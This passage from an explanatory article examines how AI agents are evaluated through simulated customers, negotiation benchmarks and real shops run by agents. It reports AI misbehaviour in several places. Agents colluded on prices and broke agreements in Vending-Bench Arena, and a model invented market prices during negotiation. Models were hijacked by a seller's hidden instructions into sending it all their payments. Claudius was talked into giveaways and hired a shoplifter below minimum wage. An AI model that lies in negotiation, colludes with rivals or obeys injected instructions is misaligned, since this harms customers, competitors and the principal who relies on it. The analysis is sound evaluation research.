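A newer or stronger model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Asking for more realistic behavior doesn't reliably help either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as they had hoped, but it expressed uncertainty twice as often as people and showed less emotion than before. Its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Some newer tests build emotion into the customer's role. *τ-Emotion-Bench*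 (2026) lists 12 benchmarks, and three of them, including itself, do this. Simulated angry customers still need to be checked against real angry customers.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

Simulators also rated the agent generously. When the survey asked whether the agent felt human ("no", "partially" or "yes"), GPT-5.1's average answer was more than one step higher than people's. However, it rated the agent slightly lower than people did on whether it had completed the task.

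The automatic check often disagreed with the participants as well. They considered the task a success in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the check misses most of what customers care about. But participants can't see the database, so they could be satisfied even if the agent had sent a refund to the wrong card. A company therefore needs both measures.

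### Different speakers, different errors

For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most combinations of age group and dialect or country. Each person completed four of 18 shop tasks with a GPT-4o agent.

The researchers first ran all 115 shop tasks with four simulators. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who changed simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

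The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who mainly speak Standard American English, and in 39.4% with Black Americans who mainly speak African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study selected participants by race and dialect together, so it can't show which features of their messages caused the difference. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

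A test with the standard simulator would give a single success rate, which would not show that the agent serves some customers worse. The simulator's calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants. These smaller groups had about 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, so even a perfect simulator would show an error of several points by chance.

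The researchers gave the simulator a nationality by adding a typical name and a home city to its instructions. This lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 points for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria.

### Do simulators make the tasks too easy?

Both studies suggest that, on average, agents succeed more often with simulated customers than with real people. Zhou and colleagues found that the success rate with most general-purpose simulators was higher than the 63.6% measured with people. In the other study, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers on the 18 selected tasks and 45.2% of the time with Americans. That gap is small, and it disappears for speakers of Standard American English.

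The studies seem to disagree about the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulators make these look too hard, because the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but did so in 31% of conversations with Americans. However, they grouped the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and the hardest group contained the tasks it failed all five times. An agent with a 30% chance of success on a task with the simulator will still fail five times in a row 17% of the time (0.7⁵), which puts the task in the hardest group with a score of zero. Any later test, even one with the same simulator, can only match or exceed that score. Likewise, tasks on which the agent succeeded all five times can only score the same or lower with people. Running the simulator again after grouping the tasks would show how much of the pattern is due to luck.

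The evidence from tasks of moderate difficulty is better. In one group of tasks, the agent succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but only 39% of conversations with Americans, and the way the tasks were sorted doesn't guarantee a difference in that direction. However, the group contained only three tasks.

Part of the average gap may come from the experiments. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% with simulators. In one of their tasks, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, hear all the options and take the most expensive. A participant who skims these instructions may accept the wrong skateboard and fail the task. A real shopper could also be vague or change their mind, but wouldn't have instructions to misread.

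### Following a script and behaving like a person

A simulator can also go wrong by ignoring its instructions. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, tested seven simulators on 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 turned the customer's instructions into an average of six requirements, such as not inventing an order number, and then graded the conversations. A simulator gets credit for a conversation only if it meets every requirement that applies.

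Changing the simulator moved the agent's average success rate from 64.4% to 79.6%. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulator had broken its instructions. In one, it said it was turning off airplane mode on its simulated phone but never did. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions forbid.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that simulated customers are too easy partly because they give information away early. But Jain and Sandhu found that the agent's success rate was about 4 points lower, on average, when the simulator did this. In successful conversations, the agent also made about one fewer tool call. GPT-5.5 can probably get the information by asking, so receiving it early saves work without affecting the result. A weaker agent might forget to ask, and receiving the information early would hide that fault.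 The comparison also mixes easier and harder tasks, so it can't establish cause and effect.

Jain and Sandhu say their score measures how well a simulated customer follows its script, not how realistically it behaves. Many real customers open with their name and phone number, which would break the rule against early disclosure. Others give up halfway or misremember what they ordered. The grader also misses some departures from the script. In phone-support tasks, it flagged no error in 23 of the 54 conversations where the simulated customer failed to take an action it should have taken.

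In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) test how human-like simulated users are, without measuring task success. They took 795 real conversations from four public collections and had a model summarize what each user wanted and how they wrote. A simulator then played each user. The researchers compared the variety of its vocabulary with that of real users and had another model judge how human it sounded.

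Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sounded the most human, followed by GPT-4o and then GPT-5. Zhou's group also tested three of these models, and their User-Sim Index ranks them in the opposite order, with GPT-5 at 72.4, GPT-4o at 71.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 62.0. The two studies use different conversations and measures, but their disagreement shows that no simulator can be called the most human without saying how it was tested.

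The choice of judge may explain some of it. The main judge in *MIRRORBENCH* was Claude Sonnet 4. When it compared a real user with an imitation by Gemini 2.5 Pro or by Claude Sonnet 4 itself, it judged the imitation more human over half the time. GPT-4o's average score for resembling the real user ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, depending only on the judge. Human raters agreed moderately well with Claude Sonnet 4 about which imitations were better, so its scores are still of some use.

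Imitating a particular person is harder than sounding human. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and gave each person's simulator a detailed profile of them. The simulators usually matched their person on whether to choose a product, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product. Such a simulator could help test whether customers can complete an order, but it would be a poor way to predict which coffee will sell.

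### Using simulators and people together

Simulated conversations are far cheaper than conversations with real people. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, Gemma-31B followed its instructions fully in 84.5% of conversations and cost less than 2 cents per conversation. Sun and colleagues paid participants $15.50 an hour. In *Lost in Simulation*, a session of four tasks took about 37 minutes, so at that rate each conversation would cost about $2.40 before recruitment costs. Simulators can also run the same task hundreds of times overnight, which makes it practical to measure an agent's consistency or check every new version for faults.

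A simulator can rank agents correctly even if its success rates are wrong, for example if it makes every agent look 10 points better. Neither of the studies with people tested whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each used only one agent with its participants. Hathidara and colleagues cite an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulators with user profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, but it covered only mathematics tutoring and writing documents. The ranking could be wrong if developers had trained one of the agents against the same simulator, since that agent might have learned to rely on polite, complete answers.

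Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and both easy and hard cases. Suppose a chain of coffee shops wants an agent to handle complaints and has ten candidates. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect some conversations between people and one of the agents. Use half of them to choose and adjust the simulators, and the other half to check that the simulators also match people they weren't adjusted to.
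2. Run all ten agents on 200 tasks with three different simulators. At Gemma-31B's price, the customer's side of these 6,000 conversations would cost about $105. Report the results for each simulator separately, and treat a lead that appears with only one of them as unproven.
3. Have people talk to the two best agents, with 150 conversations each, at a cost of about $720. Include the age groups and dialects of the chain's actual customers, and report success rates for each group.

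With success rates near 65%, 150 conversations per agent would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 15 points. A smaller sample could still reveal a serious problem, such as an agent that succeeds 80% of the time with simulators and 50% with people. It couldn't confirm that an agent with a 3-point lead is better. In that case, the chain might reasonably choose the cheaper agent.

Even in this last step, people are playing a role. Someone paid to return an imaginary air purifier hasn't lost any money, and has little reason to lie about when it broke, threaten a bad review or come back angry the next day. Paid participants may also be more patient than customers, or less careful because the result doesn't affect them. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations with poor role-playing, but in a check it also rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that one researcher judged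 good. This filter may have removed some of the confusion that real customers bring. The shoppers in the Rufus study only had to put a product in their basket, so none of them had to decide whether a $200 jacket was worth the money. Testing claims about customers who have something to lose requires field experiments with those customers.

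## Negotiation and competition with other agents

A customer returning a product mostly wants the agent to succeed, but a supplier wants it to pay more, and a rival gains when it does badly. Researchers usually test agents in negotiation and competition by having another AI agent play the other side. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but the score then depends on both agents.

### How SocialReasoning-Bench works

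Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests whether an agent serves its user's interests in two kinds of deal. In the calendar task, the agent handles a meeting request for a single day. It has a score from 0 to 1 for how much its user likes each time slot. The requesting agent has the opposite preferences, and its first request always clashes with the user's calendar. At least three slots are free for both parties.

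In the marketplace task, the agent buys one product. It knows the most its user would pay, and the seller knows the least it would accept, which is always lower. Negotiation theorists call the range of deals that both sides could accept the *zone of possible agreement*. The seller opens above the user's limit, so an agent that accepts the opening price always overpays.

In the published results, every tested agent negotiates against Gemini 3 Flash, so that differences in score come from the agents themselves. Each negotiation lasts at most ten rounds.

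*Outcome optimality* is the share of the available value that the agent gets for its principal. *Due diligence* measures the agent's process. It is the share of the agent's decisions that match what a fixed "reasonable-agent" policy would have done in the same position. The policy gathers information before acting, opens with an offer that favors the principal, and concedes only when it has run out of better options.

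Suppose the coffee shop needs a second-hand grinder. The owner would pay up to £500 and the seller would take £300 or more, so there is £200 to divide. At a price of p, the outcome score is

(500 − p)/(500 − 300)

The negotiation might go like this (the numbers and the policy's choices are invented):

| Seller's price | What the agent does | What the policy would do | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| £560 | Checks the owner's limit and notes | The same | Yes |
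| £560 | Offers £320 | The same | Yes |
| £520 | Offers £360 | The same | Yes |
| £480 | Offers £460, which the seller accepts | Offers £400 | No |

The agent scores 0.75 for due diligence and 0.2 for the outcome. If the seller would also have accepted £400, the outcome score could have been 0.5, so one bad decision cost the owner £60. The due diligence score weights every decision equally, even though this one mattered far more than the others.

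The outcome score also doesn't distinguish between a deal above the buyer's limit and one exactly at the limit, since both score zero. The owner would rather go without the grinder than pay £550, but an agent that paid £550 would score no worse than one that paid £500.

### Deals that close at bad prices

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models booked the meeting or bought the product almost every time, so they would have scored nearly perfectly on a test of completion alone. But in the marketplace, all four had outcome scores at or near zero.

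Microsoft classifies each negotiation by whether each of the two scores reaches 0.5. An agent that scores below 0.5 on both is "negligent", as GPT-4.1 was in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models were "ineffective" in roughly 90% of these tasks, meaning they followed the policy in at least half of their decisions but still got a poor deal.

The calendar results were better. Every model scored at least 0.5 on both measures in more than half of the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%. Microsoft also says that calendar outcomes were below the midpoint on average. That is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Flash's results, because if 90% of its outcomes scored at least 0.5, its average was at least 0.45. The two statements may refer to different prompts, since Microsoft ran each model once with a basic prompt and once with a prompt telling it to consult every source and push for the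 best result. The second prompt raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

### Does the reference policy get good deals?

A good process should make good results more likely. If three models mostly follow the policy and still end up with almost nothing, they may be departing from it at the decisions that matter most, as in the grinder example. Or the seller may refuse to go much below the buyer's limit, whatever the buyer does. It may also be that the policy itself is bad at bargaining.

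Microsoft reports no outcome score for the policy, so its results don't show which of these is right. It could find out by having the policy play the buyer in the same tasks against the same seller. If the policy averaged 0.6, the models would likely be getting poor deals because they depart from it. If it also scored near zero, a high due-diligence score would show only that an agent follows a method that doesn't work on this seller.

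It is also unclear how objective the due-diligence score is. The announcement describes a deterministic policy, while the software's documentation, Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, says that a language model judges every task on four dimensions, including due diligence. Perhaps the judge decides whether an action matches the policy. By default, the judge is the model set for the agents, so a model can grade itself.

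Later work from the same research group shows that AI buyers can get good deals in at least one version of the marketplace. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) adapted the task in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* and scored the buyer's share of the surplus in the same way. GPT-4.1, which had been negligent in 95% of the original tasks, averaged 0.80, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.985. But the buyers faced three opponents that the paper doesn't name, and the adaptation may have changed other things too. The results therefore can't show how much of GPT-4.1's improvement came from easier sellers.

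Hua and colleagues also found that a buyer can do badly simply by offering too much at the start and revealing its limit. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to negotiate. Before training, its first offer averaged 96% of the most it could pay (about £478 in the grinder example), and 62% of its opening messages revealed its limit or budget. After training, it opened at 36% of its limit (about £180), and its average score rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

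Training on the marketplace task raised the model's score on haggling over Craigslist listings from 0.32 to 0.50 but lowered its score on negotiating a job contract from 0.48 to 0.37. Getting a good deal in the job task depends on finding out which terms the other side cares about least, and opening with a very low price doesn't help with that. A high haggling score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could negotiate a lease.

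### The same agent against different opponents

Two people running the same benchmark can give an agent different opponents. If a tester using Microsoft's software names one model and keeps the default settings, that model plays both buyer and seller for up to 20 rounds. Its score can't be compared with the published scores, which came from 10 rounds against Gemini 3 Flash.

When Microsoft instructed the agents requesting meetings to manipulate the assistant, the calendar scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fell substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often refused to deal with the manipulative agents.

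Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, an earlier simulation, lets many buying and selling agents trade with each other. According to Microsoft, agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time without considering others. This does little harm when all the sellers are honest and charge similar prices, but once sellers learn that agents do this, they have more reason to answer quickly than to make a good offer. InfoQ (2025) also reports that when a seller hid instructions to the buyer in its messages, GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to that seller.

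Vending-Bench Arena is a version of the vending-machine test in which agents compete for the same customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. After learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

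A small example shows how much such a balance depends on the rivals. Suppose two machines share 100 customers a day and sell cans bought for £1 each. If both charge £2, each sells 50 cans and makes a profit of £50. If one cuts its price to £1.80 and attracts 80 customers, it makes £64 and the other makes £20. If both charge £1.80, each makes £40. The same price cut therefore earns an agent £64 a day against a rival that keeps its price at £2 and £40 against one that matches it.

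### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Google DeepMind has had language models play poker and Werewolf against each other. Poker is a convenient game for showing that there may be no best player at all. Imagine three agents:

- A bluffs constantly.
- B folds unless it has a strong hand.
- C never folds.

A beats B, because B keeps folding to bluffs. B beats C, because C pays to see every strong hand that B holds. C beats A, because bluffs don't work on a player who never folds. Say that the winner of each pairing gains an average of £10 per session from the loser, and that two copies of the same agent break even. The average result per session then depends on who else is playing:

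| Ten opponents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 like A, 2 like B, 2 like C | £0 | −£4 | +£4 |
| 2 like A, 6 like B, 2 like C | +£4 | £0 | −£4 |
| 2 like A, 2 like B, 6 like C | −£4 | +£4 | £0 |

Each agent comes first in one group and last in another. If all three play each other equally often, they all average zero, so they would tie in a ranking even though every pairing is lopsided. More games would make these averages more precise but wouldn't show which agent is best.

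In Werewolf, a player's score also depends on teammates. A few players are secretly werewolves who know each other, and the rest try to identify them by talking and voting. A good player can lose because the other villagers vote foolishly. To compare two models, a tester can put each in the same seat in turn, with the same roles and other players. In poker, the tester can similarly deal the same cards twice and have the agents swap seats.

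An agent's results depend on its opponents, and testers can deal with this in several ways, which work best together. One is to test the agent against a varied pool that resembles the people and agents the principal will face, including stubborn and dishonest ones. The average result still depends on the mix of opponents, so testers have to report the mix.

Some opponents should be unfamiliar, since an agent tuned against one simulated seller may have learned that seller's quirks. Testers can check for this by keeping a few opponents out of development and comparing how well the agent scores against familiar and unfamiliar ones.

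Testers can compare scores from different months if the reference opponents stay fixed. A commercial model is a poor choice of opponent because its provider may change or withdraw it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a counterpart whose offers come from explicit rules. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a language model only puts these offers into words. TERMS-Bench also includes an "oracle" policy for reference, which helps show whether a poor result comes from a weak negotiator or from a seller who leaves little room to bargain. But developers can easily learn fixed rules, which is another reason to include unfamiliar opponents.

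Finally, the tester should publish the result of every pairing along with the average. Sixteen agents make 120 pairings, so playing 50 games per pairing would take 6,000 games. With the full table, the coffee shop's owner could work out an average for the kinds of supplier the shop deals with. The owner could also see which opponent does the agent the most harm, which matters because suppliers who deal with the same agent every week will look for its weak point.

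### When other agents hold the information

Other agents can also make a task harder without competing. In a large company, much of the work is finding out who knows something and getting them to act. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) introduces a test of this called Incognita. It keeps the success conditions of 18 customer-service tasks from τ-bench but changes how the agent reaches the information and tools it needs.

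In one setting, the agent has all the tools. In another, it has to ask a single assistant who holds them all. In the hardest, six simulated colleagues each hold some of the tools and information, and nobody tells the agent who has what. These colleagues answer only questions within their own job and never refer the agent to someone else.

Four OpenAI models succeeded in 83% of runs on average with direct access, 74% with one assistant and 45% with six colleagues. The change from one assistant to six colleagues affected them very differently:

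| Model | Fall in success rate | Could chance alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63 points | No |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 points | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 points | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 points | Yes |

The best and worst models were about 6 points apart with one assistant and 52 points apart with six colleagues, so the harder setting revealed differences that were much smaller in the easier one. The ranking is uncertain, however. When the researchers repeatedly split the 18 tasks in half at random, the rankings from the two halves mostly matched, but not often enough to rule out chance.

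The models usually found the right colleague but often didn't get the information they needed. They failed in 118 of 216 runs with six colleagues. In 94 of them, the agent never tried to change anything in the shop's database, and in 72 it had approached the right source but didn't get the information. Hsu and Lu can't tell whether the agent asked badly or the colleague answered badly. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning turned off, played all the colleagues, which may have caused some of the failures. Real colleagues would also usually refer the agent to the right person ("ask Maria in returns"), so part of the drop comes from the simulated colleagues being unusually unhelpful. Adding referrals, or giving the agent a list of who does what, would show how large that part is.

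### Later dealings, power and local customs

SocialReasoning-Bench treats each negotiation as a separate encounter. Suppose the coffee shop's agent saves £40 on an order of beans by threatening to leave the supplier. When beans run short in December, the supplier remembers the threat and serves its other customers first, and the shop loses £300 in sales. A test that ended with the order would give the agent a high score. To include such effects, a tester could have the same pair trade ten times, let both sides remember what happened, and score the agent on its total result across all ten trades. Vending-Bench Arena is closer to this because its rivals compete for a simulated year, so they have time to react to a broken agreement.

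Reputation also spreads to people who weren't part of the deal. If other suppliers hear about the threat, they may ask the shop for payment in advance. A test with two agents can't show this, and a marketplace with many agents shows it only if the agents can tell each other about past deals or look up records of them.

Power also affects what counts as a good negotiation. Microsoft gives the example of scheduling a meeting with a senior executive, where pushing too hard for a convenient slot may damage a valuable relationship. Microsoft scores every negotiation the same way, whoever the counterparty is, so an assistant loses points for letting the executive choose the time. A tester could describe the relationship in the task and ask the principal beforehand how much a better slot is worth.

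The tasks are in English and based on American business life. An opening offer of 36% of the buyer's limit might be normal at a flea market in one country and insulting in another, so an agent trained to bargain hard could do well on the benchmark and offend most of the suppliers it meets in other countries. Testing for this would require translating the tasks and making the simulated seller react as local sellers do.

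### When winning is the wrong result

The two sides in SocialReasoning-Bench have opposite preferences, so whatever one gains, the other loses. In many real negotiations, both sides can do well. Suppose the user rates a 9:00 meeting at 1.0 and an 11:00 meeting at 0.9, while a colleague rates them at 0.1 and 0.9. Most people would consider 11:00 the sensible choice, because it is only slightly worse for the user and much better for the colleague. But 9:00 would score higher if only the user's preference counted.

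Other tests score the result for everyone. *CalBench* (2026) treats scheduling as cooperation and compares how much the agents disrupt their calendars with the least disruption that someone who could see every calendar could achieve. HICO-Bench, the test in *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), checks whether a plan fits both participants' private conditions. These measures are better for colleagues arranging a meeting but less suitable for buying a grinder, because the owner has asked the agent to get a good price and the seller can protect its own interests.

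Some ways of winning a negotiation or competition are unacceptable. In the task based on Craigslist listings, training on examples of negotiation raised the share of the small model's messages that mentioned market prices from 4% to 30%. The model had no information about market prices, so it made some of them up. Hua and colleagues count this as a limitation, but the outcome score still improves when the seller believes a lie. Vending-Bench Arena has a similar problem, because agents can all make more money at the customers' expense by keeping to a minimum price. In many countries, it is illegal for real competitors to agree on one.

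Hard bargaining can also backfire when both sides do it. If the grinder's buyer refuses to go above £320 and the seller refuses to go below £480, they run out of rounds and lose the £200 gain they would have shared from a deal. Having the agent negotiate with a copy of itself would reveal this problem, provided that the tester reports how many deals fail and how much value the two sides lose. A test against accommodating sellers would miss it. The tester should also count lies and broken promises separately, so that a better price can't make up for them.

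## Businesses run by agents with real money

Since 2025, a few companies have tested agents by giving them real inventory, real bank accounts and customers who can shop elsewhere. A bad deal in these tests loses real money, unlike one in a simulated negotiation. The tests can reveal problems that no simulator's designer thought of. But nobody can repeat them under identical conditions, and a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part.

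### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on the chat service Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes.

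People did all the physical work. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. The customers and their money were real, but the staff also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool couldn't send real emails.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent, Claudius, misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but it was much worse at refusing discounts. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, then into applying them to prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee had made a light-hearted request for a cube, and others soon wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the metal cost, and a large order of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

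The shop lost money. Because this was a single episode, the decisions made by the agent, Claudius, are better evidence of its ability than the loss is, and several were bad regardless of luck. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where nearly every customer was staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

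At the end of March, the agent reported a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it couldn't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this, but mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive, which may have contributed. The agent's instructions said it was using email when it was really using Slack.

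### What changed in the second phase

A later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months that followed, when the shop did much better:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Agents | A shopkeeper | A shopkeeper, a "CEO" and a merchandise designer |
| Places | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
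| Cost of each item | Not always visible to the agent | Always visible |
| Payment before ordering | No special tool | Payment links |
| Result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

The researchers also required the agent to check both the price and the delivery time with its research tools before quoting either. Its prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the changes that helped most.

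The effect of the CEO agent is less clear. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had to approve the shopkeeper's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, so a tester who counted only discounts would have wrongly concluded that it was strict.

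Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the same months. Employees also grew tired of asking for deals, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it easier to profit from the cubes.

People also prevented some losses, so the shop's profit partly reflects their help. The agents were ready to fix a price in January for 400 pounds of onions, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee named Mihir was now the company's chief executive, so the project's staff had to take back control.

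Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to exploit the agent in their own newsroom, and the reporters also found ways to get free items. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the office business that he didn't think humans could "do much better" (Fortune, June 2026). Testing that would require a person to run the same fridge for the same customers.

### Andon Labs' shop and café

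In 2026, Andon Labs moved from office fridges to retail. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company gave Luna, an agent that uses Claude models, $100,000 and a corporate card to run the shop. Luna hired the staff and chose the stock, which includes books, candles and snacks.

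News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Andon Labs staff were involved in a dismissal at the shop that made news in August as an AI firing a person. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months the agent did nothing. Andon Labs then prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and the lab's staff reviewed the decision and carried it out.

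This is evidence that the agent will apply a rule when someone points it to the rule and the worker. It is also fairly good evidence that Luna would not have done so unprompted, since it had months to act. Andon Labs replayed the situation with seven models and claims, in a post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, that most models would have made the same decision. The replay makes one real decision repeatable, but it begins after people had already noticed the problem.

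The shop's finances are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether its account covered the rent. NDTV reports that the balance fell by $38,814, from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. (The $62,000 loss reported in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* may actually be the remaining balance.) Five months' rent comes to $37,500. If the rent came out of that account, the rest of the business nearly broke even, but if the lab paid it separately, the shop lost almost $39,000 on everything else. The workers are formally employed by the lab, with guaranteed pay, so it is also unclear whether the account covered their wages. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Petersson blames the losses on Luna's leniency and lack of business intuition. That may be right, but an experienced shopkeeper might also have struggled to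 cover the rent by selling candles.

Some customers also come to see a shop run by an AI. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in Luna's voice after 13 days, acknowledges that novelty brings people in once. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) suggests that the shop's only clear purpose is to market Andon Labs. Sales from publicity are a poor guide to what the same agent would earn in an ordinary shop.

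Unless somebody quits or sues, a balance also leaves out how the agent treats its staff. Entrepreneur reports that Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. Luna often messaged employees late at night, and it posted one person's salary in a public Slack channel.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, run by another agent, Mona. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), many suppliers asked for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that an AI can't have. Instead of looking for the cheapest electricity supplier, Mona signed a three-year contract with one that would accept it as a customer. An overpriced contract would look like bad judgement in the accounts, but Mona had fewer suppliers to choose from than a human manager with a BankID. A simulated café would probably have left out this problem,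 which matters to anyone planning to use such an agent in Sweden. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that the café lost $6,000 under a Gemini model before Andon Labs switched to GPT. Since the models ran the café at different times, their results don't show which is the better manager.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Running several businesses per model at the same time makes comparisons fairer. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Three models started five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents weren't allowed to contact strangers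 to make sales. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours, and all fifteen lost money.

| Model | Loss of each business | Average loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 | $698 |
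| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 | $128 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by average profit, $113 ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. Whether that gap could be luck depends on how much each model's results varied. The standard deviation was about $95 for Astra's five businesses and $171 for Claude's, so the standard error of the gap is

√(95²/5 + 171²/5) ≈ $88

The $113 gap in average loss is about 1.3 standard errors. Allowing for the small number of businesses, the 95% interval runs from roughly $100 in Claude's favor to $325 in Astra's, so the result doesn't establish which model would lose less on average. If the true gap were this size and results varied this much, Andon Labs would need about 24 businesses per model to detect it reliably. Much of the variation comes from one of Claude's businesses, which sold same-day funeral programmes and lost $503, about half of Claude's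 total loss.

The gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Neon is clearer, at $167 with a standard error of about $54. But it may mainly reflect how much each model spent. Faisal reports that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule very strictly. An agent that left all five accounts untouched would have ranked first because it would have lost no money.

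Claude may have come closer to running a viable business, although it finished second. Adding losses to revenue puts spending at roughly $1,711 for Claude and $1,410 for Neon, so Claude earned back 41 cents of every dollar it spent and Neon 9 cents. Every sale came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's ads bought something. Faisal compares this with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people. At that rate, Claude would have sold more than twice as much and nearly covered its costs, provided that the extra orders cost little to fill. However, the 4% figure is a weak baseline because it doesn't come from people who had $1,000 and 77 hours to start the same kinds of business.

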